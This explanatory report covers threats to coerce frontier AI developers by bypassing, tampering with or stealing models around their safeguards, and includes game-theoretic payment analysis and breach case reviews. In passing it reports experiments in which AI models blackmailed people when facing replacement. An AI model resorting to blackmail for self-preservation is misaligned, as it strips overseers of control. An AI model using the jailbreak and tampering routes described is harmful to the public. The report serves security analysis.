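# Attacks on the safeguards of frontier AI models as a means of coercing their developers

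## How a deployed model is guarded and how its developer could be coerced

The most capable AI models run on computers that their developers control. A customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives a copy of the model. The developers try to keep these models from helping with certain things, above all cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their measures for doing this, called safeguards or guardrails, include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who holds the account.

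Safeguards also give an attacker something to threaten. Someone who could reliably defeat them might demand that the developer pay, keep silent about something or drop a policy, and threaten to let the public use the model without its limits if the developer refuses. This would be coercion, which means making someone act by threatening a harm that one can carry out or withhold. No publicly known case against an AI developer has all the parts of this scenario, but some have happened separately. Judging them requires knowing what the safeguards consist of and who can change them.

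### The path of one request

Claude Fable is the strongest model that Anthropic offers to the general public. Under the rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, anyone may have the model search source code for security flaws. The rules don't allow the same search on compiled programs (software in the form that machines run, without the source code that people wrote), because that is more commonly an attacker's technique.

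The first safeguard depends on the user's account, so the same question can get different responses for different users. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Mythos has some of the safeguards on cybersecurity or biology relaxed. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programs, according to Anthropic's announcement of the current versions, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Within general access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Each company decides which users belong in which group.

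Along with the user's words, the model receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from whoever built the application. This is the developer for a chat site, and usually the business customer for a product built on the model. The system prompt can provide some protection. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. But it is a weak safeguard. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, cites advice from the software security project OWASP against using the system prompt as a security control.

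Refusal training works at a deeper layer, in the model's weights. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse). Changing this layer means changing the model, which mostly only the developer can do. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own examples, which gives customers a limited ability to change it. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests screening customers' training data. It also concedes that refusal training changes the model's surface behavior but not its underlying abilities.

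Because the abilities remain, developers surround the model with classifiers, separate models that screen requests, answers or internal signals and block what they score as dangerous. Fable 5.1 uses two in sequence for cybersecurity. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer). Anything the probe flags as cyber-related goes to a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The probe presumably comes first because it is less expensive to run. Probes need little computing power and add hardly any delay, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while a language model doing the same job is slower and more expensive. Other classifiers read the text of the request, or read the answer as it is generated and stop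 it partway.

If the classifiers flag the request about the compiled program, the user may still get an answer. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead of Fable 5.1, within its own limits. The developer can retune this whole layer without changing the main model, and routinely does. For example, Anthropic adjusted the classifiers between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 so that they would block harmless work less often.

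The last layer is a record of use that can help detect attacks after they happen. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company has required since 9 June 2026 that prompts to these models, and their outputs, be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 that month, it said the records would help it catch new jailbreaks and attacks that operate across many requests, and it promised to log each time a person viewed the records. Anthropic has since loosened this arrangement. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described automated monitoring that runs on customers' own clouds, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own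 servers. Some of the evidence of an attack through those customers' accounts would then be on servers that Anthropic doesn't control.

The developer controls almost everything, and the customer controls the system prompt and perhaps the logs. But the developer is a company with thousands of accounts and machines, and someone in it has to be able to loosen a classifier's threshold, if only to fix one that blocks too much. How many people can do that, and whether one of them could do it alone, matters a great deal for what follows. The Frontier Model Forum's overview of these measures does not cover organisational security, so it does not answer either question.

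### Three routes to leverage

An attacker could bypass these layers, tamper with them, or copy the model's weights without the safeguards.

Bypass means getting past the safeguards from outside, as a user, without changing anything in the developer's systems. It takes an account and either skill or patience. The usual method is a jailbreak, and the most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests (the threshold for "many" varies by study). Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Taking over a vetted organisation's account would also count as bypass, since the developer's systems would still be working as configured, but for the wrong person.

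A jailbreak becomes less useful for coercing a developer once the developer can block it or many people know about it. The developer can train a classifier against it. After a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, as one of four measures of severity. Wide diffusion makes a jailbreak more dangerous to the public, but it leaves a would-be coercer with little leverage, because they can no longer offer to keep it secret.

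Tampering means changing or switching off safeguards inside the systems that the developer or its suppliers control. An employee may have the power to alter those systems, as may an intruder who has taken over the right account. Fable's weights already hold everything that its twin, Mythos, can do, and the two differ in the safeguards around them. An attacker who could change those safeguards for general users would not need to steal or retrain anything. Break-ins at these companies do happen. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. To tamper with safeguards, an intruder would still have to reach the systems that run them and keep the change in place after somebody noticed it.

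To steal a model's weights, an attacker must be able to read them where they are stored and copy them out unnoticed. The thief then needs specialised hardware to run the model, but can bypass every layer described above. Rescorla explains that users of open models, whose weights the developer publishes, can leave out the filters and undo the refusal training by training the model further. The same is true of a stolen copy. Like an open model, a stolen copy also cannot be recalled, and closing an account or repairing a classifier has no effect on it once it runs on someone else's machines.

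*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that each policy commits its developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Developers' progress is less certain. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), a secondhand account of another report, states that security assessments put both companies below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's scale. The scale runs from 1 to 5 and grades protections by how capable an attacker they should withstand.

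(Distillation is a relative of copying. Someone puts millions of questions to a model and trains a new one on the answers. This needs only user accounts, but it yields an imitation, and Fable's classifiers look for it.)

### From ability to outcome

None of these routes amounts to coercion by itself. A complete case would have five steps:

1. The attacker gains the ability to defeat the safeguards, by whichever route.
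2. The attacker proves this to the developer.
3. The attacker makes a demand and attaches a threat to it.
4. The developer decides whether to comply, refuse, repair the weakness, take the model offline or call in the authorities. It may well do several of these at once.
5. The attacker carries out the threat or drops it, and the ability behind it either survives or does not.

The second step is difficult, at least for a bypass. An attacker who demonstrates a bypass convincingly also reveals part of what the developer needs to repair, and the developer may find the rest in its logs. A vague claim reveals less, but the developer has less reason to believe it. Tampering presents a different problem, because a visible change to the safeguards gives the developer reason to reverse it and look for the intruder. Bargaining theory can help assess whether a threat could still work despite these difficulties.

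Developers' accounts of their safeguards provide evidence about the first step and about how quickly a developer could make repairs in the fourth, but not about the demand or the outcome. A developer can be impossible to coerce even if its model is easy to jailbreak, for instance because it makes repairs quickly or because the jailbreak unlocks nothing important.

The fourth step depends on what the developer stands to lose. Harm to the public matters most with the latest models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threat is unusual because this harm would fall mainly on third parties, who have no say in how the developer responds.

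The company would also suffer losses. It has told customers and governments that its safeguards are good enough for release, and it would lose their trust if those safeguards failed publicly. While the model is offline, it earns nothing, and customers who have built products on it have to use something else. Regulators may also intervene. CNAS's list of possible responses to a serious jailbreak includes repairs, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access.

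A developer that refuses every demand may still end up with a worse product, because the natural response to a new threat is to make the classifiers stricter. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously at launch, knowing that they would catch harmless requests, and said that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Making the classifiers stricter still would disrupt more of this work, whether or not the attacker carries out the threat.

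### Extortion, orders and vulnerability reports

People who contact a developer about a broken safeguard can want very different things. Extortion is unlawful coercion for money or another benefit, and its simplest form is a demand for payment in return for not publishing a jailbreak or stolen weights. Others might want the company to change its policy, such as to end a contract, release a model or stop releasing one. Such a demand is still coercion if it comes with a threat of harm, and may well be a crime, but the developer faces a different choice. It might have to pay only once, while a policy change is public, lasts, and affects people outside the dispute.

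A government can also compel a developer to act, and the developer may feel the same sort of pressure. But a lawful order has a different authority behind it, because it comes from a known body that acts under a statute and must answer for its use, as when the US Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5. A person can think such an order foolish or disproportionate without equating it with extortion.

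In practice, the most important distinction is between coercion and vulnerability disclosure, the ordinary practice of telling a company about a flaw so that it can repair it. The test is whether the reporter would hand over the finding regardless of what the company does in return. This is a better test than whether money changes hands, because developers also pay for legitimate reports and testing. They run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports on terms the company set in advance, and they commission red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. A researcher who announces a publication date to hurry a repair exerts pressure but asks only for the repair. Someone who threatens to publish unless the company pays fails the test, even if the threat is politely worded.

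A company can mistake a researcher's disclosure for extortion, and bad reporting channels make this more likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need to be able to report any jailbreak quickly and safely, and that policymakers and users should learn that it exists. Without such a channel, a researcher who has had no reply and threatens to go public can look to the company much like an extortionist.

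Two related subjects use the same vocabulary but differ from coercion of a developer. In the first, criminals use AI against other people. *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies* (Cawley, 2025) reported a case in which Claude was used to target other companies. Even if such a criminal goes on to extort the victims, nobody has made a demand of the AI developer. In the second, the model itself makes the threats. Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated company, and five of them resorted to blackmail in roughly 80% or more of runs without being instructed to, for example when they faced replacement by another model. Those experiments concern what a model may do on its own, and involve no outside attacker who can defeat its safeguards.

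## When a threat against a developer works in theory

If someone threatens to publish a jailbreak unless the developer pays, and the developer refuses, publishing it earns the attacker nothing, helps the developer repair the weakness, and gives the police more to investigate. A developer that knows this might refuse and expect the attacker to drop the threat. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, using examples such as strikes, kidnappings, hijackings and, more recently, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). None of their models is about AI developers. The models mostly assume that the attacker can do harm, and deal with the demand, the victim's decision and what the attacker does next.

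### Making a threat believable

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats that the threatener would want to carry out anyway from threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. A firm that threatens to match a competitor's price cut is only announcing what it would do in its own interest. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would rather not strike, whether or not the employer gives in. To be believed, the union must make backing down impossible or very damaging to itself, in a way the employer can see.

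Schelling illustrated the point with a game between two players, North and East, who each have two moves. North would like to leave the status quo for an outcome that is better for North and worse for East. East can respond with a move that hurts them both. If North goes ahead, East does best to accept it, because retaliating only adds to East's losses. But if East can commit beforehand to retaliating, North has to choose between mutual damage and the status quo, and keeps the status quo. The commitment has to depend on what North does, because East gains nothing by committing to one move regardless.

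Extortion also requires a promise. "Pay or I publish" gives the victim no reason to pay unless it also means "if you pay, I won't publish". In another of Schelling's games, East has to commit to both the threat and the promise at once, even though East would do better by breaking the promise after North complies. The promise can be harder to make believable than the threat. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely intend to stay silent, but they may find no way to guarantee that silence.

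Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, reduced blackmail to four outcomes: the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts this or punishes the victim. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the threat is somewhat implausible from the start. Ellsberg listed four ways the threatener can address this: make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit that is lost if the threat isn't carried out, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which is easier for someone who is irrational.

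A threat can work without convincing the victim if it worries them enough. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) retells a case from 1958, in which a woman showed a bank teller a glass of what she said was acid and demanded money. Throwing it would only have lengthened her prison sentence, but the teller paid. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. The teller had little reason to resist because the money belonged to the bank. Banks responded by introducing systems that staff could not override. A manager at an AI company who receives a demand could be in much the same position, with the company's money to spend and a personal interest in ending the threat.

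Victims can use commitment too, but they have to do it before the threat arrives. Most of Schelling's examples take the decision away from the person who would be threatened. A time lock on a vault keeps the bank's staff from opening it, even under threat. Watchmen who work in random pairs are harder to bribe and to threaten. Similarly, threatening one of a developer's employees should achieve much less if no employee can loosen the classifiers alone.

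### What a kidnapper can demand

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, asked how large a ransom a kidnapper could get. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate and extend the game. The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, demands a ransom D from the hostage's family. The family offers an amount C between 0 and D. The kidnapper may then kill the hostage in anger, with probability a × (1 − C/D), where a is between 0 and 1. This probability falls from a to zero as the offer rises from nothing to the full ransom. If the hostage is still alive, the kidnapper makes a calculated choice between release and killing. Finally, the police catch the kidnapper with probability q.

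| Outcome | Kidnapper's payoff | Family's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Release for ransom C, kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Release, police catch the kidnapper and return the ransom | −X | 0 |
| Killing, kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
| Killing, police catch the kidnapper | −Z | −W |

Here W is the family's loss if the hostage dies, and Z is at least as large as X because the penalty for killing is no lighter. Selten solved the game backwards. At the last choice, a calculating kidnapper always releases the hostage, since killing brings in no money and may bring a heavier penalty. If that were the whole story, the family could offer almost nothing. The ransom therefore depends entirely on the risk of an angry killing. The family pays in full as long as the demand is no higher than

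D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q)

and the kidnapper demands exactly this amount. Kidnapping is worthwhile only if a/(1 + a) × W is greater than q × X. With invented values of $50 million for W, 0.5 for a and no chance of capture, the ransom is about $16.7 million. If a is zero, so is the ransom.

Raising q, the chance that the kidnapper is caught, to 0.2 raises the ransom to about $20.8 million, because the family now has some chance of getting the money back, but the kidnapper is still worse off on average. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on what happened to the hostage. They found that release may stop being the kidnapper's best choice if the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who release hostages than those who kill them. In the extortion of a developer, this would be a reason to pursue attackers at least as hard after they carry out a threat as after they take a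 payment.

Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted the game to ransomware, where the hostage is a set of files and the criminal can take the money without unlocking them. This option can hurt the criminal. If unlocking the files takes some effort and the police rarely catch anyone, the criminal has a reason to cheat. Victims expect this and don't pay, so the attack isn't worth making. Accidental failures also reduce the ransom. If the files have a one in five chance of being unrecoverable even after payment, the highest ransom falls by a fifth. A criminal does best with a reputation for being "tough but fair", earned by destroying the files of those who refuse and reliably restoring the files of everyone who pays.

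It would be hard for someone threatening an AI developer to build such a reputation. A ransomware victim can check whether the files open again, but a developer that pays for silence about a jailbreak, or for the deletion of stolen weights, can't confirm that the attacker kept the promise. If the attacker breaks it, the developer may or may not find out.

Cartwright and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the criminal knows what the victim would lose. A criminal who sets a ransom for wealthy victims will sometimes attack a poorer one, who refuses and loses the files. Similarly, an attacker who overestimates a developer's losses might demand too much, be refused, and then do the damage, although both sides would have preferred a smaller payment.

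### Refusal and deterrence

A victim who expects more than one attack also has to consider what the next attacker will infer from a payment. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the game. The government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that an attack fails outright. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain from it. If they take hostages, the government concedes or refuses. The terrorists gain from a concession, but some also value the publicity or martyrdom they get when the government refuses, or even when the attack fails. The government pays for protection whether or not there is an attack, and if the terrorists take hostages, it also suffers a loss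 whether it concedes or refuses. It doesn't know how large the loss from refusing will be until it knows who the hostages are.

A pledge never to negotiate prevents attacks only under four conditions. Terrorists must believe the pledge, the government must know beforehand what it would lose by refusing, the terrorists must want only concessions, and protection must be good enough to stop attacks from succeeding. Sandler and Arce consider each of these doubtful in practice.

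Cartwright and colleagues built a similar game for ransomware and worked out how good protection has to be to deter an attack. The victim spends E on protection, and the criminal either stays away, for a payoff of zero, or attacks. If the attack fails, the criminal loses F. If it succeeds, the criminal demands C, and the victim pays if the files are worth more than C to them. The victim loses E either way, plus the ransom or the value of the files if the attack succeeds. The criminal stays away only if the chance of failure is at least C/(F + C).

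This is a demanding standard when attempts are cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ransom is $10 million. If a failed attempt costs the attacker $100,000, protection has to stop 99% of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. If a failed attempt costs $10 million, stopping half of them is enough. A developer can therefore discourage attackers by making failure more expensive, as well as by making success less likely. That is probably easier against someone who has to break into a company than against someone who needs only an account and some patience. (Experiments have begun to measure what it costs to find a jailbreak.)

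One victim's protection can also help or harm other potential victims. In the ransomware game, victims with a lot to lose may spend enough on protection to make a whole type of attack unprofitable, which protects everyone. Sandler and Arce describe the opposite effect in terrorism, where better protection in one country sends terrorists to another. A developer that protects its systems well might likewise send attackers to a competitor or a supplier.

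### A payment rule

These ideas fit into one simple rule. Suppose an attacker demands an amount R, and let L be the developer's loss if the attacker carries out the threat. If the developer refuses, this happens with probability p_n. If it pays, the probability is p_p, which is above zero because the attacker may cheat or lose control of the secret. Paying also invites k extra attacks in the future, on average, each of which costs the developer c. On average, then, paying costs R + p_p × L + k × c, while refusing costs p_n × L. Paying is worthwhile only if

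R < (p_n − p_p) × L − k × c

The attacker's threat raises p_n, and the attacker's promise lowers p_p. The last term is the cost of being known to pay.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let L be $50 million, p_n 0.6 and p_p 0.4, so that paying reduces the risk by 20 percentage points, which is worth $10 million. If k is 0.5 and c is $8 million, future attacks cost $4 million, and the developer should pay at most $6 million. If a quick fix cuts L to $5 million, the reduction in risk is worth only $1 million. That is less than the $4 million cost of future attacks, so the developer should refuse to pay any amount. With the other values unchanged, paying makes sense only if L is above $20 million.

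The ceiling depends heavily on how far the developer trusts the attacker. If the developer were certain that the attacker would keep the promise, p_p would be zero and the ceiling would rise from $6 million to $26 million.

The developer should expect to pay less than the ceiling. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because any price in a certain range leaves both sides better off than the worst case. How they divide the range depends on who can hold out. With p_n at 0.6, a fully reliable attacker and no future attacks, the rule allows up to $30 million. Selten's formula gives only $18.75 million for the same loss and risk, because the family can offer less than the full demand and accept a little danger. Cartwright and colleagues find that a criminal does better by refusing counter-offers, although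 almost all genuine ransomware gives victims a way to make one.

A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak has to investigate, and probably has to make its classifiers stricter, whether it pays or not. These costs may be large, but they don't belong in the rule because they are the same either way.

Other losses are missing because they fall on someone else. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*, an economic study that models several firms over several periods, starts from the fact that paying makes future attacks more likely for other firms as well as for the payer. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore pay more readily than is good for society. It may also be too quick to refuse if the threatened harm would fall mainly on the public. A developer that wants to take the public into account should include both effects, and it isn't obvious in general which is larger.

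Insurance also affects the decision to pay, because the insurer may cover part of the ransom or the loss. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, based on interviews with 65 professionals, identifies ways insurance could both encourage and discourage payment.

If the attacker wants silence or a change of policy, R is what the developer loses by complying. This loss is harder to estimate than a sum of money, and it may keep growing for as long as the developer complies.

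### Jailbreaks, tampering and stolen weights

Ransomware victims are usually in a hurry while the criminal can wait, but with a jailbreak the attacker is more often short of time, because engineers can use each day of negotiation to find and repair the weakness. L falls as they make progress, and the ceiling may drop below zero before the two sides agree.

The attacker also has to weigh convincing the developer against helping it fix the flaw. Lapan and Sandler studied a related trade-off in a later model, which Sandler and Arce summarise. In the model, a government can't see how strong a terrorist group is and has to judge from its first attacks. A large opening attack may convince the government to give in, but if the government refuses, the group has fewer resources left. The trade-off is harsher for someone with a jailbreak, because demonstrating it also strengthens the developer's position.

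Paying would give the developer little protection in any case, because the attacker can't unlearn the jailbreak, may already have shared it, and can't stop someone else from discovering it independently. All of this raises p_p. The rule could still favour paying if the developer could not find or repair a jailbreak that unlocked something very dangerous, but the developer could then take the model offline instead. The cost of doing so would be high, but it would set an upper limit on L, provided that the developer acted before anyone used the jailbreak to do harm.

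With tampering, L depends on how long the change lasts. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that altered safeguards cost the developer $2 million a day and that it can restore them in three days. L is then $6 million, and with the same probabilities and future costs as before, the ceiling is below zero. If restoring them took two months, L would be $120 million and the ceiling $20 million. The developer learns from the demand that someone is inside its systems, so it starts a search that may end the attacker's access. L also depends on whether the developer can be sure that it has removed the intruder, because restoring the safeguards once doesn't reduce L by much if the intruder can change them again.

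Stolen weights are a harder case. The developer can't recall them, so no repair reduces L, and the attacker can't prove that no copy remains. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the same problem with a group called Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, which promises to delete the stolen data of companies that pay but offers no technical proof that it will. If payment doesn't change the risk at all, then p_n equals p_p, and no loss, however large, can justify paying.

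But with a very large loss, even a small reduction in risk is valuable. Suppose L is $500 million and payment lowers the probability of release only from 0.6 to 0.55. That reduction is worth $25 million, and subtracting $4 million for future attacks still leaves a ceiling of $21 million. Paying could therefore look reasonable even to a developer that mostly distrusts the thief. However, the thief still has the weights and can demand more money. If paying once makes a second demand of $25 million certain, the whole benefit is gone. The payment would then only delay a release, which has some value because a stolen model is less dangerous once better defences exist or other models can match it.

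The thief may also have reasons not to publish the weights. Anyone could use them once they were published, so the thief would lose whatever the copy was worth as a secret and could no longer use it to make another demand. This lowers p_n for a thief who wants money, but not for one who wants the model to be public.

### Promising never to pay

A developer could announce in advance that it will never pay. An attacker who believed this, and wanted only money, would have no reason to make a demand. The United States and Israel have declared such a policy towards hostage-takers. According to Schelling, staking one's reputation on a pledge works only if other people can see both the pledge and the outcome. A company that could pay in secret would risk little by breaking its word. A no-payment policy is therefore much more convincing if the developer also commits to disclosing any payment. This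 commitment matters most when the attacker is asking for silence.

The main objection is that nobody will believe the policy when lives are at stake. Sandler and Arce call a no-negotiation pledge "time inconsistent", meaning that a government can sincerely want to make it but later want to break it once terrorists hold valuable enough hostages. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. If governments with an explicit policy gave in over a small number of hostages, an attacker might doubt that a company would refuse to give in to a threat to help strangers build biological weapons. Cartwright and colleagues reach a similar result even when no lives are at stake. In a single encounter, a victim who would lose more than the ransom by refusing will pay it, so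 a threat to refuse isn't credible.

One reply is that a large developer can expect further demands, and giving in to one would weaken its position in all the others. Cartwright and colleagues accept that this reasoning may apply to governments and firms that criminals attack repeatedly. The prospect of further demands makes refusal more credible, but a sufficiently terrible threat can still outweigh any number of later ones.

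Another response is to remove the developer's ability to pay. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty as ways to hold a government to its pledge. Similarly, a company's board could deny its managers the authority to pay, or a law could forbid it. Schelling's warning about commitments applies here. If the attacker is also committed and neither side can back down, the harm happens although nobody wanted it. People may also use commitments less than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory bargaining game in which players took advantage of the chance to commit in advance, but not as much as predicted.

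A better reply, at least for jailbreaks and tampering, is that paying may not save anyone. Whether it does depends on the difference between p_n and p_p, but the objection takes for granted that it will. The developer can usually protect people more reliably by repairing the weakness or taking the model offline. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B argues similarly about Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters in the Krebs on Security article. She advises victims to refuse at once, because negotiating encourages the group to harass them more and its promises are worthless. Some victims reportedly pay anyway, perhaps as much to stop the harassment as to contain the data.

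This reply is much weaker for stolen weights, because the developer has no repair to offer instead, and a tiny reduction in risk might be worth a great deal if many lives depended on it. A pledge never to pay is therefore most believable for jailbreaks and tampering, where the developer would normally have good reason to refuse anyway, and least believable for weights, where the developer would have to rely more on preventing the theft. Even a firm pledge does not deter an attacker who wants publicity or wants to harm the company.

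### The missing numbers

None of these works gives real values of L, p_n, p_p, k or c for an AI developer, and small changes in these values can change the answer. In the example with a ceiling of $6 million, raising p_p from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling to $1 million, and raising it to 0.55 makes any payment a mistake. A developer in the middle of an incident could hardly tell these probabilities apart. Ellsberg thought such estimates were subjective, and that successful blackmail was therefore an art that logic could not fully explain.

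A developer can estimate part of L by running drills and timing how long it takes to repair a jailbreak or restore altered safeguards. It is harder to estimate p_p and k, because they depend on what attackers do after a victim pays. Drills can't show this, and victims who pay have little reason to publish the results.

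## Reported extortion and break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

As of 6 December 2026, no public report described anyone using control over a model's safeguards to make a demand on its developer. Most reports that mention both AI models and extortion describe people using the models to commit crimes. SC Media UK's *Anthropic's Claude Harnessed in Data Extortion Scheme*, for example, describes criminals who used Claude to help extort at least 17 organisations, including several healthcare providers and a defence contractor.

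The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, since a developer that received such a demand would have good reasons to keep it secret. Several other incidents included some of the five steps of a complete case.

| Target and date | What the intruder reached | Known demand | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | None | Told staff and the board, but not the public | Press reports |
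| Salesforce, 2025 | Its customers' records | Money, from Salesforce or from each customer | Public refusal | The gang's website and Salesforce's message to customers |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data and, the thieves claim, source code | Ransom of unknown size | Payment, according to one unnamed person | Mercor confirms the theft but has not mentioned a ransom |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An employee's account and private code | None | Repairs and a $6,500 bounty | Press reports, with OpenAI's confirmation of the repairs |
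| NVIDIA, November 2026 | Unknown, if anything | Threat to leak data after 10 days | None reported by 18 November | A listing without any stolen files |

There is no sign that any of these intruders reached the systems that run a model's safeguards.

### The theft from Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) described how the company became a victim of an attack on LiteLLM, a free third-party tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials from the machines that installed it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

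An extortion group called Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, and published samples. It also began auctioning the data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). It wasn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data, but security researchers thought TeamPCP had started working with the group. TeamPCP had also announced that it wanted to work with extortion groups to target the affected companies on a large scale. With a similar arrangement, an intruder who tampered with a developer's systems would not need to know how to run an extortion campaign, because another group could run it.

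Mercor confirmed the theft only gradually. In early April, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported as certain only that the attack on LiteLLM had reached Mercor, that Mercor had contained it, and that at least one major client had paused its work. On 25 June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts that Massachusetts has posted online, stated that an intruder had access to some systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. In a public update that day, Mercor (2026) said that the theft affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. A class action against the company alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed. That would be about 0.8% of five million, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

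The Next Web reported that TeamPCP published the malicious versions of LiteLLM on 27 March and that they were available for about 40 minutes. But according to Mercor, the intruder was already in its systems on 24 March. Either one of these dates is wrong or the intruder had another way in.

The evidence that Mercor paid a ransom is weak. It comes from *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which cites one unnamed person familiar with the situation. Mercor's notice and its public update don't mention a ransom. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* noted that the auction listing had vanished from the gang's site for no clear reason. A payment would explain this, but so would a private sale or a problem with the site.

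The Center for AI Safety added that the hackers might release or sell the data anyway. An anonymous online analysis, *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, relays a claim by Lapsus$ that Mercor paid and that the group kept offering the data to private bidders. The claim rests only on the word of the thieves, who had data to sell. If it is true, the payment did little or nothing to reduce the risk, and under the payment rule no ransom would have been worth paying.

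Paying a ransom could not have undone some of the damage. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, apparently because the theft might have exposed how Meta selects and labels its training data. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Mercor's customers faced the possible loss of their own secrets, but any ransom negotiations were between Mercor and the thieves. By late June, Mercor said that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it, but did not say whether that included Meta. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, a supplier can regain its customers' trust within a few months of a serious theft.

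Information about how a developer trains its models might help someone study the models' safeguards, but it doesn't let that person switch them off. The Mercor case is therefore evidence about how a demand reaches a company in the AI supply chain and how the company might respond, but not about whether an attacker can gain control of safeguards.

### Demands on Salesforce and NVIDIA

A demand on Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, came closer to what an AI developer would face. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a group called ShinyHunters had tricked employees of Salesforce's customers over the phone and stolen more than a billion records. In October 2025, the group named more than three dozen of these companies on its website, including Toyota, FedEx and UPS, and offered to drop its demands on all of them if Salesforce paid.

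The group extorting Salesforce threatened to harm other people unless the company paid. An AI developer would face the same kind of demand if someone threatened to open its model to criminals. Salesforce refused, and told its customers that it would not "engage, negotiate with, or pay any extortion demand". After the deadline passed, the group published data from several companies, including the airline Qantas.

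Refusing may have been easier for Salesforce than it would be for an AI developer. The thieves had deceived employees of its customers, and when the group threatened to use another set of stolen records, Salesforce could say that those records were not stolen through a flaw in its core platform. A developer would have difficulty saying the same if its own safeguards had failed.

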